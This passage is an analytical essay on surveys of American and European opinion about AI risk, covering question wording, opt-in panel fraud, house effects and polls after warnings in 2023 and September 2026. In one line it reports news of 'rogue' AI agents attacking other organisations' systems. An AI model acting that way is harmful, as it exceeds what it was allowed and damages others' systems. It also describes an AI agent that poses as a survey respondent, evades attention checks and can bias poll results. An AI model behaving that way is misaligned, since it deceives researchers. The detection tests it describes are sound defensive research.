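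Leaving out "not sure" can have a larger effect. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed a question on whether AI would personally harm or benefit people. Forty-three percent expected harm, 24% expected benefit and a third were not sure. Yam compared the unsure group to undecided voters. If Pew had made them choose and they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, 64% of respondents would have expected harm. A headline could then have said that most Americans expected AI to harm them, even though no one's opinion of AI had changed.

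More detailed answer scales can also reduce the share of people who choose the middle option. Rethink Priorities based its question about good and harm from AI on one in Monmouth's January 2023 poll, but offered more steps between the extremes. It found that 19% expected equal amounts of good and harm, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll. The balance also reversed, with 48% expecting more good than harm and 31% expecting more harm than good, compared with 9% and 41% in Monmouth's poll.

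The extra steps cannot explain all of that. Even if everyone who left the middle had moved to the positive side, the positive share would have been 36%, and that would not explain why the negative share fell. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves made people imagine hostile machines. The two polls also reached people differently, one by telephone and the other online, so the wording may not be the main cause.

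### Choosing causes from a list

When a survey asks about each danger separately, people can say they worry about all of them, but they have to choose when they can pick only a few. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and five continental European countries picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% included "robots / artificial intelligence" and 53% to 65% included nuclear war.

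The United States was at the top of that range for AI, at 16%. Americans put AI fifth on a list of eleven named causes, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and just ahead of a volcano or tsunami (15%). The 16% is compatible with the 43% who had told YouGov in June that they were concerned, because a person can be somewhat concerned about AI and still think three other things are more likely to end humanity.

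The number of choices people are allowed also affects the result. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities let people choose only one cause, and 4% chose AI. That figure is not evidence that fear of AI quadrupled by 2025.

In ranking questions, the result for AI depends on what people think of everything else on the list. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, although the two parties had been about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in YouGov's March survey. Fifty-six percent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer for AI. The 6-point gap alone could be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities had found the same pattern two years earlier, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI as the likeliest cause.

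Ranking questions can still reveal a change. YouGov (2023) gave Britons similar lists of possible causes of extinction over several years, and the share who chose AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. AI was the only cause on the list to gain after February 2022. Over the same period, Britons became no more likely to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. A question about AI alone could not have separated AI's rise relative to other dangers from a change in how likely people thought extinction was in their lifetime.

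### AI, automation or robots

Pollsters have used "artificial intelligence", "robots", "thinking machines" and "computers" in questions about similar fears. Zhang and Dafoe tested whether such terms are interchangeable. They randomly divided their 2,000 respondents into four groups of about 500 and gave each group one term: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Each group was asked which of ten technologies used it. The table shows six of the ten.

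| Technology | Uses AI | Uses automation | Uses machine learning | Uses robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |

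Differences of more than about 6 points are unlikely to be due to chance, and many of the differences here are far larger. The word "robotics" made people think much more of factory machines, and much less of software, than "AI" did. People applied "automation" to nearly everything. More than a third did not think Siri and similar assistants used AI, and most did not associate web search with it, so answers to a question about AI in 2018 left out much of the AI people were already using.

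A second experiment tested whether people's opinions changed when a question mentioned AI, robots or both. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned a third of the sample to each version and asked whether the technology "requires careful management". The share who agreed was 84% for AI, 82% for robots and 82% for both. These differences are within sampling error, but so many people agreed with every version that the choice of term had little chance to affect the result. A similar experiment on fear of losing work would be more useful for interpreting series such as Chapman's, in which the item changed from robots to computers and then to AI.

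Zhang and Dafoe's experiment still helps interpret one comparison over time. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, compares their 2023 survey of ten European countries with a 2017 European Commission survey. Agreement rose from 88% to 92%, but the older question was about "AI and robots" and the newer one was about AI alone. In the experiment, naming AI alone drew about 3 points more agreement than naming both, with a margin of error of about 4. The change in wording could explain the whole European rise. It cannot explain the rise from 53% to 68% in people who "totally" agreed, because that share differed by only 2 points in the experiment.

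### When wording distorts a trend

The published share can be treated as the sum of two parts:

published share = share under neutral wording + effect of the wording

No wording is perfectly neutral, so the first part is an idealisation, but it helps to show what happens when a pollster asks twice:

published change = change in opinion + change in the effect of the wording

If a question's wording stays the same and affects people equally at both dates, it doesn't distort the measured change. For example, a slanted question that always adds 10 points to worry overstates the level in each survey but still measures the change between surveys correctly. So a poorly worded question that has been repeated is often more useful for measuring a trend than a new question with better wording.

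Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their question on careful management invites people to agree. But it did so in both 2018 and 2023, so they argue that the American rise from 83% to 91% can still reflect a change in opinion. The 83% matches the average of the three versions in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, so the rise for AI alone is closer to 7 points than 8. The share who said they did not know fell by 6 points over the same five years, which suggests that much of the rise came from people forming an opinion rather than changing one.

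A change in wording between surveys can create a trend on its own. Comparing YouGov's first pause question with the plain version from the following week shows a 12-point fall in support, from 69% to 57%. With the same wording at both dates, the fall was 8 points. Pew's change of wording after 2021 raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Changes in answer format are a bigger problem because they affect results much more than small changes in wording do.

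Keeping a question's wording the same will probably, but not certainly, keep the wording's effect on answers the same. Some effects depend on how many people are undecided. If an alarming phrase influences only people without a settled view, its effect shrinks as they make up their minds, and the published trend will understate a real rise in worry.

### When "AI" itself changes meaning

The most serious problem for the longer series is that people in 2015 and 2026 may have had different things in mind when they heard "AI", which pollsters can't prevent by repeating the same question.

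A decade ago, participants in a survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, were most worried about a robot physically harming them after acting on what it had learned (Rodriguez 2017). They saw self-driving cars and machines in the home as riskier than systems that diagnose diseases or help the police predict crime. A year later, respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey were given a list of ten technologies and most often associated social robots and virtual assistants with AI. The list had no chatbot like ChatGPT, which did not yet exist.

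People's complaints about AI had changed by 2025, when Pew asked those who rated its risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Yam told 80,000 Hours that 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% inaccurate information, 17% loss of control and 9% job losses. Inaccurate information is a more natural complaint about a chatbot than about a household robot. But Yam said a notable share of the answers still mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films decades older than any of these surveys.

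A survey result can change because people imagine something different when they hear "AI", even if nobody's opinion of any particular technology changes. Suppose that 60% of people think of robots, and half of them are worried. The other 40% think of software, and a fifth of them are worried. In total, 38% are worried. If chatbots become common and only 20% still think of robots, the total falls to 26%, even though the share worried within each group stays the same. If chatbots worried people more than robots did, the total would rise instead.

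Defining AI in the question solves only part of this problem. In both 2018 and 2023, GovAI's researchers told people that AI meant "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence". That definition covers both a spam filter and a system that writes software, and people will still think of whichever example they know best. Definitions can also influence opinion. In 2018, the researchers showed each person five current uses of AI before asking whether they supported developing it. The uses came from a list that included translating languages, diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam. The list included no weapons or fake videos, so the 41% who supported development had seen a rather favorable selection.

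The change in what people understand "AI" to mean most affects comparisons between polls taken before and after ChatGPT's release, such as Monmouth's two polls. The later series from Pew and YouGov are easier to interpret because people have had similar products in mind since 2023, even though those products have become far more capable.

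## Does the answer depend on who is surveyed and how?

Two polls taken less than three months apart in early 2023 found different age groups most worried about AI. In Monmouth University's January telephone poll, the oldest Americans were the most worried that AI could threaten human existence, while in YouGov's April online poll, the youngest were the most concerned that AI would end the human race.

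Surveys had disagreed in the same way eight years earlier. In late 2014, weeks after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end humanity, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence...* reports that young people were more than twice as likely as older people to say AI probably would end humanity. A few months later, Monmouth University found that older people were slightly more worried.

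| Poll | Method | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, late 2014 | Online, opt-in | 38% (under 30) | 17% (over 65) |
| Monmouth, April 2015 | Telephone | 42% (18–34) | 49% (55 and over) |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Telephone | 46% (18–34) | 61% (55 and over) |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Online, opt-in | 60% (under 30) | 30% (65 and over) |

The two 2023 polls agree much more closely on the national total. Monmouth found that 55% were worried, and YouGov found 46%, or 53% excluding people who were not sure.

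Monmouth University wrote that worry "decreases with age" but gave figures that rise with age, so one of the two may be a misprint. The figures are probably right, because weighting them by the size of each age group gives an average of 55%, which matches the published total. Swapping the figures for the oldest and youngest groups would give 53%.

### Chance and timing

The gap between age groups in Monmouth's 2023 poll is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points if the number of interviews in each group matched its share of the population, so chance could nearly explain it. The gap in YouGov's poll is 30 points, with a margin of about 12, assuming a design effect like that of its later surveys. The two gaps run in opposite directions, so they differ by 45 points, which is too much for chance to explain given a margin of about 18.

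The months between the polls can't explain much of the difference either. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause both came out in March 2023 and may well have alarmed young people, but the same news would also have had to halve worry among older people, from 61% to 30%, in about ten weeks. It also wouldn't explain why the two pollsters had already disagreed in 2014 and 2015.

That leaves the methods. The pollsters reached different people, in different ways, and asked somewhat different questions.

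### False answers in opt-in panels

Opt-in panels usually reward people for each survey they complete, and some members click through as fast as they can without answering truthfully. Pollsters call these members bogus respondents. They distort results most for young adults, as Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* showed in 2024.

In a December 2023 poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) identifies it as a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, the firm that runs the longest survey series on AI and extinction. In January 2024, Pew asked 5,140 members of its own randomly recruited panel five of the poll's questions, in the same words and format.

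| Answer among adults under 30 | Opt-in poll | Pew's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that "the Holocaust is a myth" | 20% | 3% |
| Abortion should be illegal always or except in special circumstances | 48% | 23% |

Every other age group on Pew's panel also had 3% agreeing about the Holocaust, so the apparent generation gap vanished.

In an earlier test in February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those who said they were under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, though the true share rounds to zero. Many of these people may be neither young nor Hispanic. Pew's researchers suspect that they choose those identities to get past screening questions and reach the reward.

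False answers matter most when the true share is small. If b is the fraction of respondents who answer falsely, then:

published share = (1 − b) × share among genuine respondents + b × share among false respondents

Suppose 5% of the respondents in a sample are false. The table compares two cases. In the first, the false respondents choose at random among the five answers on YouGov's scale, so a fifth of them choose "very concerned". In the second, they all choose "very concerned".

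| Genuine share "very concerned" | Published share if the 5% pick at random | Published share if the 5% all tick "very concerned" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 18% | 18% | 22% |
| 50% | 49% | 53% |

Bogus respondents can make a view held by one person in a hundred look two or six times as common as it is, but they barely change the result for a view held by half the public. This is why a poll can be badly wrong about Holocaust denial and roughly right about presidential approval. Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew Research Center's work on methods, makes the same distinction in Pew's *Q&A*, published in May 2026. She adds that bogus respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", which makes the last column closer to their real behaviour than the middle one.

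False respondents do more damage when they cluster in one group. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000, 200 people say they are under 30, and these include all 50 false respondents, who all say they are very concerned. If 18% of genuine respondents of every age are very concerned, the poll reports 39% for people under 30 and 18% for everyone else. The national figure is 22%, only 4 points too high, but the poll shows a 21-point generation gap that doesn't exist.

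### Could false answers have reversed the age pattern?

False respondents could have produced part of the age gap in YouGov's April 2023 poll. For them to have produced all of it, with genuine under-30s only as concerned as people over 65 (30%), about 43% of the under-30s would have had to be false respondents, all of whom said they were concerned.

The Holocaust poll gives a rough idea of how many false respondents are realistic. If they caused the entire gap between 48% and 23% on abortion, they made up at least a third of the supposed under-30s. If the April 2023 poll had that many, and all of them chose a concerned answer, 41% of genuine young people would have been concerned. The gap between young and old would then shrink from 30 points to 11, which is the most that false answers at this rate could reduce it. If the false respondents had instead split evenly between concerned and unconcerned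 answers, the poll would have understated concern among the young.

Other results from the same poll partly fit this account. YouGov found similar age gaps in concern about asteroids, alien invasion and a global inability to have children, which fewer people feared. It found no age gap for nuclear weapons or world war, which two-thirds feared. People who tick "concerned" for everything would raise measured concern much more for rare fears than for common ones. They would also say they often use AI, and 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons.

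Climate change doesn't fit this explanation, because the age gap was as large as for AI even though about half of respondents were concerned about climate change ending humanity. Young people may simply have been more afraid of several of these things. Rethink Priorities also found that belief in extinction from AI fell with age in its poll that April. The poll excluded people who failed attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer. These checks catch people who don't read the questions, but not people who read them and lie about their age.

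The bigger problem for this explanation is the gap among older people. The two pollsters differ by 31 points on them, compared with 14 points on young people, and false respondents who claim to be worried can't make older people look less worried.

### The missing worry among older people

Older people who rarely go online are hard to recruit into a web panel. They were also more worried, at least in 2015, when Monmouth University found that 56% of people who did not rely on technology at all were worried, compared with 36% of those who relied on it a great deal. But if a fifth of a group is 20 points more worried than the rest, leaving that fifth out lowers the group's figure by only 4 points.

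The interviewer may also matter, because people talking to a stranger sometimes give the answer they think sounds better. Rethink Priorities points out that this could bias answers about AI in either direction, since people may fear sounding unhinged if they expect extinction, or naive if they don't. To reverse the age pattern, young people would have to hide their worry on the telephone while old people exaggerated theirs. That could happen, since a 25-year-old might be more embarrassed than a 70-year-old to sound afraid of computers, but nobody has shown that it does.

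Telephone and web polls also record uncertainty differently. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, which almost nobody did. YouGov's respondents saw "not sure" on the screen, and 13% of those in its first April 2023 poll chose it. If older people were especially likely to choose it, that alone would lower the share of them counted as concerned online.

The difference in wording might also explain the difference in age patterns. AI could "eventually pose a threat" without causing extinction, so an older person might agree with one question and not the other. A pollster could separate the effects of wording and survey mode by randomly assigning members of one panel to the telephone or the web and to either question. Until someone does, neither pollster's age pattern is good evidence about which generation feared extinction more in 2023.

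The evidence for recent pessimism among the young is stronger. Pew and Gallup have found it in randomly recruited panels, and a Quinnipiac University telephone poll in March 2026 found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about AI and jobs.

### YouGov's dip looks different by age

Young adults also stopped being more concerned than older people in YouGov's own series. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the share of under-30s concerned about extinction fell from 60% to 27%, while the share among people aged 65 and over rose from 30% to 35%. About a fifth of adults are under 30, so the fall in their concern accounts for roughly 7 points of the 9-point national drop.

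Young people may really have become less worried once the open letter was forgotten. However, general concern among under-30s rose over the same two years in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. Gallup's national dip in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good came from people aged 30 and over, so it doesn't support YouGov's dip among young people.

Better screening for bogus respondents may also explain part of the dip. If a third of the under-30s in April 2023 were bogus and all claimed to be concerned, they raised the national figure by about 4 points, from 42% to 46%. If YouGov had removed them all by 2025, the real dip would have been 5 points instead of 9, and concern would have risen by 3 points between 2023 and April 2026 instead of falling by 1. These figures show the largest effect screening could have had, and there is no direct evidence of fraud in the AI polls. Screening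 also doesn't explain why concern among the young climbed back to 43% by 2026. Still, the size of the dip is uncertain by more than its margin of error.

YouGov has admitted to a problem of this kind in a British survey it ran for the Bible Society. The survey found that 12% of people went to church at least monthly in 2024, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young. In March 2026 YouGov said it had not properly applied some of its checks and had found fraudulent respondents in the groups the study emphasised, enough to change the key result by a few points. The Bible Society retracted the study. In the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers went from 8% to 6% between 2018 and 2024, according to Pew Research Center.

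The firm says under 1% of its British panel now fails its tests. It also says it can't apply all the new checks to old data, so nobody can fully clean the early results of a long-running survey.

### House effects and joined trend lines

Like the effect of a slanted question, a house effect doesn't distort a trend as long as one pollster takes every reading and the effect stays the same. It does distort the trend when a chart joins readings from different firms. Joining the two polls from early 2023 would show worry falling by 9 points in ten weeks, and by half among older people.

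Averaging many polls doesn't solve this if the mix of methods changes, and it has changed a great deal. In 2015 most of Monmouth's interviews were on landlines, and by 2023 most were on mobile phones. Now most surveys on AI are online. Suppose telephone polls always find 55% worried and web polls always find 46%. If three of four polls were by telephone in 2015 and only one of four in 2026, the yearly average falls from 53% to 48% even though opinion hasn't changed.

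Measuring a house effect requires two firms to ask the same question at about the same time, which has rarely happened with AI. YouGov mentions one case from April 2023, when the research firm Conjointly asked the same extinction question and got similar results. With enough such overlaps, statisticians can estimate each firm's house effect and pool the polls. But the age pattern shows that two firms can nearly agree on the whole public and still differ widely on every group within it, so one correction per firm isn't enough. The church survey also shows that a firm's bias can grow from one poll to the next, which is a worse problem.

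### Surveys that AI fills in

Fraud in opt-in surveys is older than chatbots. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) describes an American criminal case in which prosecutors charged eight people over $10 million of fake survey data sold between 2014 and 2024. The defendants had paid people they called "ants" to pose as genuine respondents.

Language models could make online surveys less reliable by posing as human respondents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes an AI agent he built to fill in whole surveys. It answers as an invented person with a given age, income and education, and remembers its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood also found that a user could instruct it to bias a poll's results in a chosen direction.

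Agents can complete surveys, but that does not prove that many are doing so. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate has conflated three things: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that join a panel and remain on it undetected. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder, because a panel company can check an account's history, device and behaviour across many surveys. Two of the five people who wrote the reply have worked for or advised Prolific, which sells access to such a panel.

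Estimates of how many online survey responses come from AI agents differ. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and in 1% or less on every other platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) flagged a share of respondents as agents that ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

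Much of the difference probably comes from what the tests detect. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. One measured typing, since agents tend to paste text or type at an unnaturally even pace. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. A third, called a reverse shibboleth, asked for something that AI does easily and people usually can't do. The study counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI, including 2.4% of the people tested in person. Someone at home who looked up an answer and pasted it in would also fail, so 6% is not far from what an all-human panel might produce.

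*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Most questions about AI risk only require ticking a box, so respondents have less reason to ask a chatbot for help.

Gordon and colleagues' lower figures are also open to question, because Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which Westwood says in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* nobody outside the company can check. The detector made no mistakes in a trial on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Its makers concluded that careless and dishonest humans remain a much larger problem than AI agents. Pew's work on young respondents, most of it from before agents could take surveys, supports that conclusion.

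Panel companies have responded by checking identity as well as answers. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists phone verification, matching against public records, and checks on location and on consistency over time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 8.6% of Verasight's respondents failed, but the sample was small (9 of 105). Only one agent evaded every test it faced, and its designer knew the tests in advance. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would currently lose money, though someone who wanted to shift a poll for political reasons might accept the loss.

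Random recruitment is a stronger defence against automated responses because people can't sign themselves up. Kennedy calculates that five automated accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's randomly recruited panel who let AI answer everything could earn about $22.

None of this affects the age reversal of early 2023, since Westwood's agent came two years later. But agents could distort the newest readings in opt-in series. Suppose that 45% of human respondents are concerned, and agents grow from 0% to 10% of the panel. If all the agents claim to be concerned, the published share rises to about 51%, and if none do, it falls to about 41%. Most changes reported by pollsters since 2023 are no larger than these shifts. Zhang and colleagues found that suspected agents did distort one result, because respondents who failed the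 tests approved much more of having AI complete surveys than those who passed, when asked whether it is ethical.

### Which American series kept the same sample frame?

According to Roser, Pew and Gallup now survey panels that they recruited at random, mostly by post, while Quinnipiac calls random landline and mobile numbers. The table compares these polls with the other long-running series.

| Series | Readings | Same sample frame throughout? |
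|---|---|---|
| Pew: concern and excitement | 2021–2026 | Yes, though some members have answered by telephone since 2024 |
| Gallup: harm and good | 2023–2026 | Yes |
| Quinnipiac: harm in day-to-day life | 2025–2026 | Yes |
| YouGov: AI ending the human race | 2023–2026 | Same opt-in panel, but all adults at first and only citizens later |
| Monmouth: threat to human existence | 2015 and 2023 | No, some of the 2023 sample came from a list and from past participants |
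| Chapman: fear of losing work to machines | 2015–2025 | No, a new survey firm took over in 2017 |

Using the same sampling frame doesn't guarantee that the same kinds of people answer. The overall response rate was only 3% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). If people who dislike technology became more likely to leave the panel, concern would appear to fall. Pew's weighting limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

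So a change of sample frame did not cause the 14-point jump in general concern in 2023 or the rise in pessimism that Gallup and Quinnipiac found between 2025 and 2026. The evidence for a trend in fear of extinction is weaker, because none of the three series that kept a random sample frame repeats an extinction question. The only repeated American measurements of that fear since 2023 come from YouGov's opt-in panel.

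## Do news events change opinion, and do the changes last?

Alarming news in 2023 may have caused a lasting rise in general concern about AI, but no survey can show that a particular event was responsible. Concern in Pew's surveys rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included two famous public warnings, and has since stayed within 2 points of its August 2023 level. New warnings in September 2026 prompted a rush of polls, in which 63% to 73% of Americans gave worried answers about AI destroying or threatening humanity. Most of the questions were new, so their results can't show how many people would have answered the same way before the warnings.

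### Five events and the surveys around them

These are the events most likely to have moved opinion:

- On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- On 22 March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called preventing extinction by AI a worldwide priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.
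- On 16 September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about what they think would follow from building superhuman AI.
- In September 2026, AI company insiders gave new warnings, and news outlets reported on "rogue" AI agents that had attacked other organisations' systems.

The table gives the last reading of a repeated question before each event and the first one after it.

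| Event | General concern | Extinction question |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Pew: 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022) | Monmouth: 44% (April 2015), 55% (January 2023) |
| Pause letter | Pew: 38% (December 2022), 52% (July–August 2023) | YouGov: no earlier reading, 46% (April 2023) |
| Extinction statement | Same two Pew readings | YouGov: 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023) |
| The book | Pew: 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) | YouGov: 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
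| Warnings of September 2026 | Quinnipiac: 55% (March), 53% (September) | YouGov: 45% (April), then 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives (September) |

Consecutive readings are at least five months apart, and many other things happened in each gap. Both warnings of 2023, the release of GPT-4 and the spread of chatbots into schools and offices all fall between the same two Pew surveys. The effect of ChatGPT's release is the easiest to judge because Pew began its second survey 12 days later. Pew found almost no change, so the release itself didn't cause immediate alarm, though the survey was too early to measure any effect of living with chatbots for months.

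The effect of the pause letter is the hardest to measure, because nobody had asked the question in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) until 12 days after the letter. Concern may have risen to 46% from, say, 36%, or it may have been 46% all along. Support for a pause fell from 69% to 61% within about a week that April, which suggests that some of the reaction was brief.

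If the letter did raise worry about extinction, the effect would normally have faded fastest at the start. Instead, measured worry fell by 3 points in the seven and a half months to YouGov's November survey, then by another 7 points over the following year. Sampling error could explain the difference, since the first fall could have been anything from 0 to 6 points and the second anything from about 2 to 12. But worry also rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, when none of the five events took place, so it evidently changes for other reasons too.

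Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people more concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since December 2022 how much people have heard or read about it. The share answering "a lot" rose 7 points by August 2023, from 26% to 33%, while concern rose 14 points. By June 2025 that share had risen another 14 points, to 47%, but concern had fallen 2 points. So if the news raised concern in 2023, its content probably mattered more than how much of it people saw.

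The book had no visible effect on national opinion. The 2-point rise in YouGov's extinction question is well within sampling error. YouGov also let people pick words for how they felt about advances in AI, and in both March 2025 and April 2026, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". The book could have had a temporary effect during the autumn, but we can't tell from the polls taken in those months, because the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 and YouGov's December question about a "threat to humanity" both used wording with no earlier results for comparison.

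### The polls of September 2026

Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher quit the leading AI company Anthropic in the second week of September and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. At least five polls on AI followed within the month.

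| Poll | Fieldwork | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published by 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
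| AP-NORC | September | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% concerned |

The London firm Public First ran the Politico poll online, starting the day after the press reported Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Landymore notes that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points is too small because it leaves out the design effect.

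The 63% includes everyone who chose "moderate", which is much milder than being terrified. The word "now" in Landymore's headline also implies a change, which a single poll can't show. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%), but the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". This is unusual, because in most other polls the parties differ most on the strongest answers.

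Respondents had also heard about the warnings. About half thought AI leaders who talk of AI killing humanity believe it, while 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. The CBS News poll in May covered AI and jobs, so it provides no baseline for this worry.

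According to Roser, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The wording makes it easy to agree, because it asks only whether future systems "could potentially" be a threat. Roser reasonably takes the result to mean that 73% believe there is a risk, but a person can believe there is a risk and think it is tiny.

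YouGov's extinction question, asked the same month, suggests how much the wording contributed. YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. If conservatives are a third of adults, and everyone else were as worried as liberals, the national figure would be 55%. The real figure is probably lower, since moderates tend to be less worried than liberals, so Quinnipiac's question drew at least 18 points more concern than YouGov's.

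The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Even after weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents.

### Did worry rise in September?

Some questions asked that month did have an earlier reading, but they disagree.

Answers to Quinnipiac's question on harm in day-to-day life had barely changed since March, but that is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because somebody could read Amodei's essay, become frightened for humanity and still expect AI to help them in daily life. Repeating a question can reveal an event's effect only if the question is about something the event would plausibly change.

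The share who think AI is developing too fast doesn't seem to have jumped either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% said so in a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late May, YouGov had found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said much the same. The two questions came from separate pollsters, so differences in their methods could hide a small rise, but a large rise is unlikely.

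By contrast, YouGov reported from its September poll for *The Economist* that concerns about AI were "rising quickly". The share of liberals worried about extinction, 61%, was also 19 points higher than in 2023. Neither result shows that the September warnings caused the increase. The previous reading was in April, so liberals' worry could have risen gradually over the summer. Conservatives were exposed to the same headlines but were no more worried than in 2023.

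YouGov took its first reading, in 2023, within two weeks of the pause letter, so that reading and the September 2026 one both come from alarming times. If the letter temporarily raised worry, comparing the two understates how far liberals' ordinary level of worry has risen. Comparing September 2026 with the quiet spring of 2025 could overstate the rise, because it would mix the long-term trend with whatever the warnings added.

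### After September

There is little evidence yet on whether the mood lasted. AP-NORC published its poll results on 8 October, but *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) labels them September 2026. Sorting polls by publication date would make these results look like evidence that worry had held up for a month.

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, a month after the warnings. In that survey, which Roser cites, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Strong opinions were therefore overwhelmingly negative, but they may have been just as negative before the warnings. The nearest earlier figure is from April, when 24% told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be "very negative". The 7-point difference doesn't show that strong pessimism fell, because "extremely bad" is a harder answer to choose than "very negative".

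YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) is a better check. YouGov has asked Americans this question since December 2024 and asked it again on 5 November. In April, in the last poll before the warnings, 46% said the effects would be negative.

### Comparing people interviewed just before and just after

A pollster can measure the effect of an event much more precisely if a survey happens to be running when it occurs. Suppose a survey is in the field from 5 to 20 September and an alarming essay comes out on the 12th. The people who answered on the 11th and those who answered on the 13th got the same questions in the same order from the same pollster, so none of the usual problems with comparing polls arise. The estimate is a subtraction:

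effect of the event = share worried among people interviewed after − share worried among people interviewed before

Political scientists call this the "unexpected event during survey" design. Its most fragile assumption is that people who answer early are like people who answer late, which usually isn't true. Keen panel members reply on the first day, while busy or reluctant ones reply after two reminders. If 45% of the keen members and 52% of the reluctant ones are worried in any week of the year, subtracting the early figure from the late one gives a 7-point effect even when nothing has happened.

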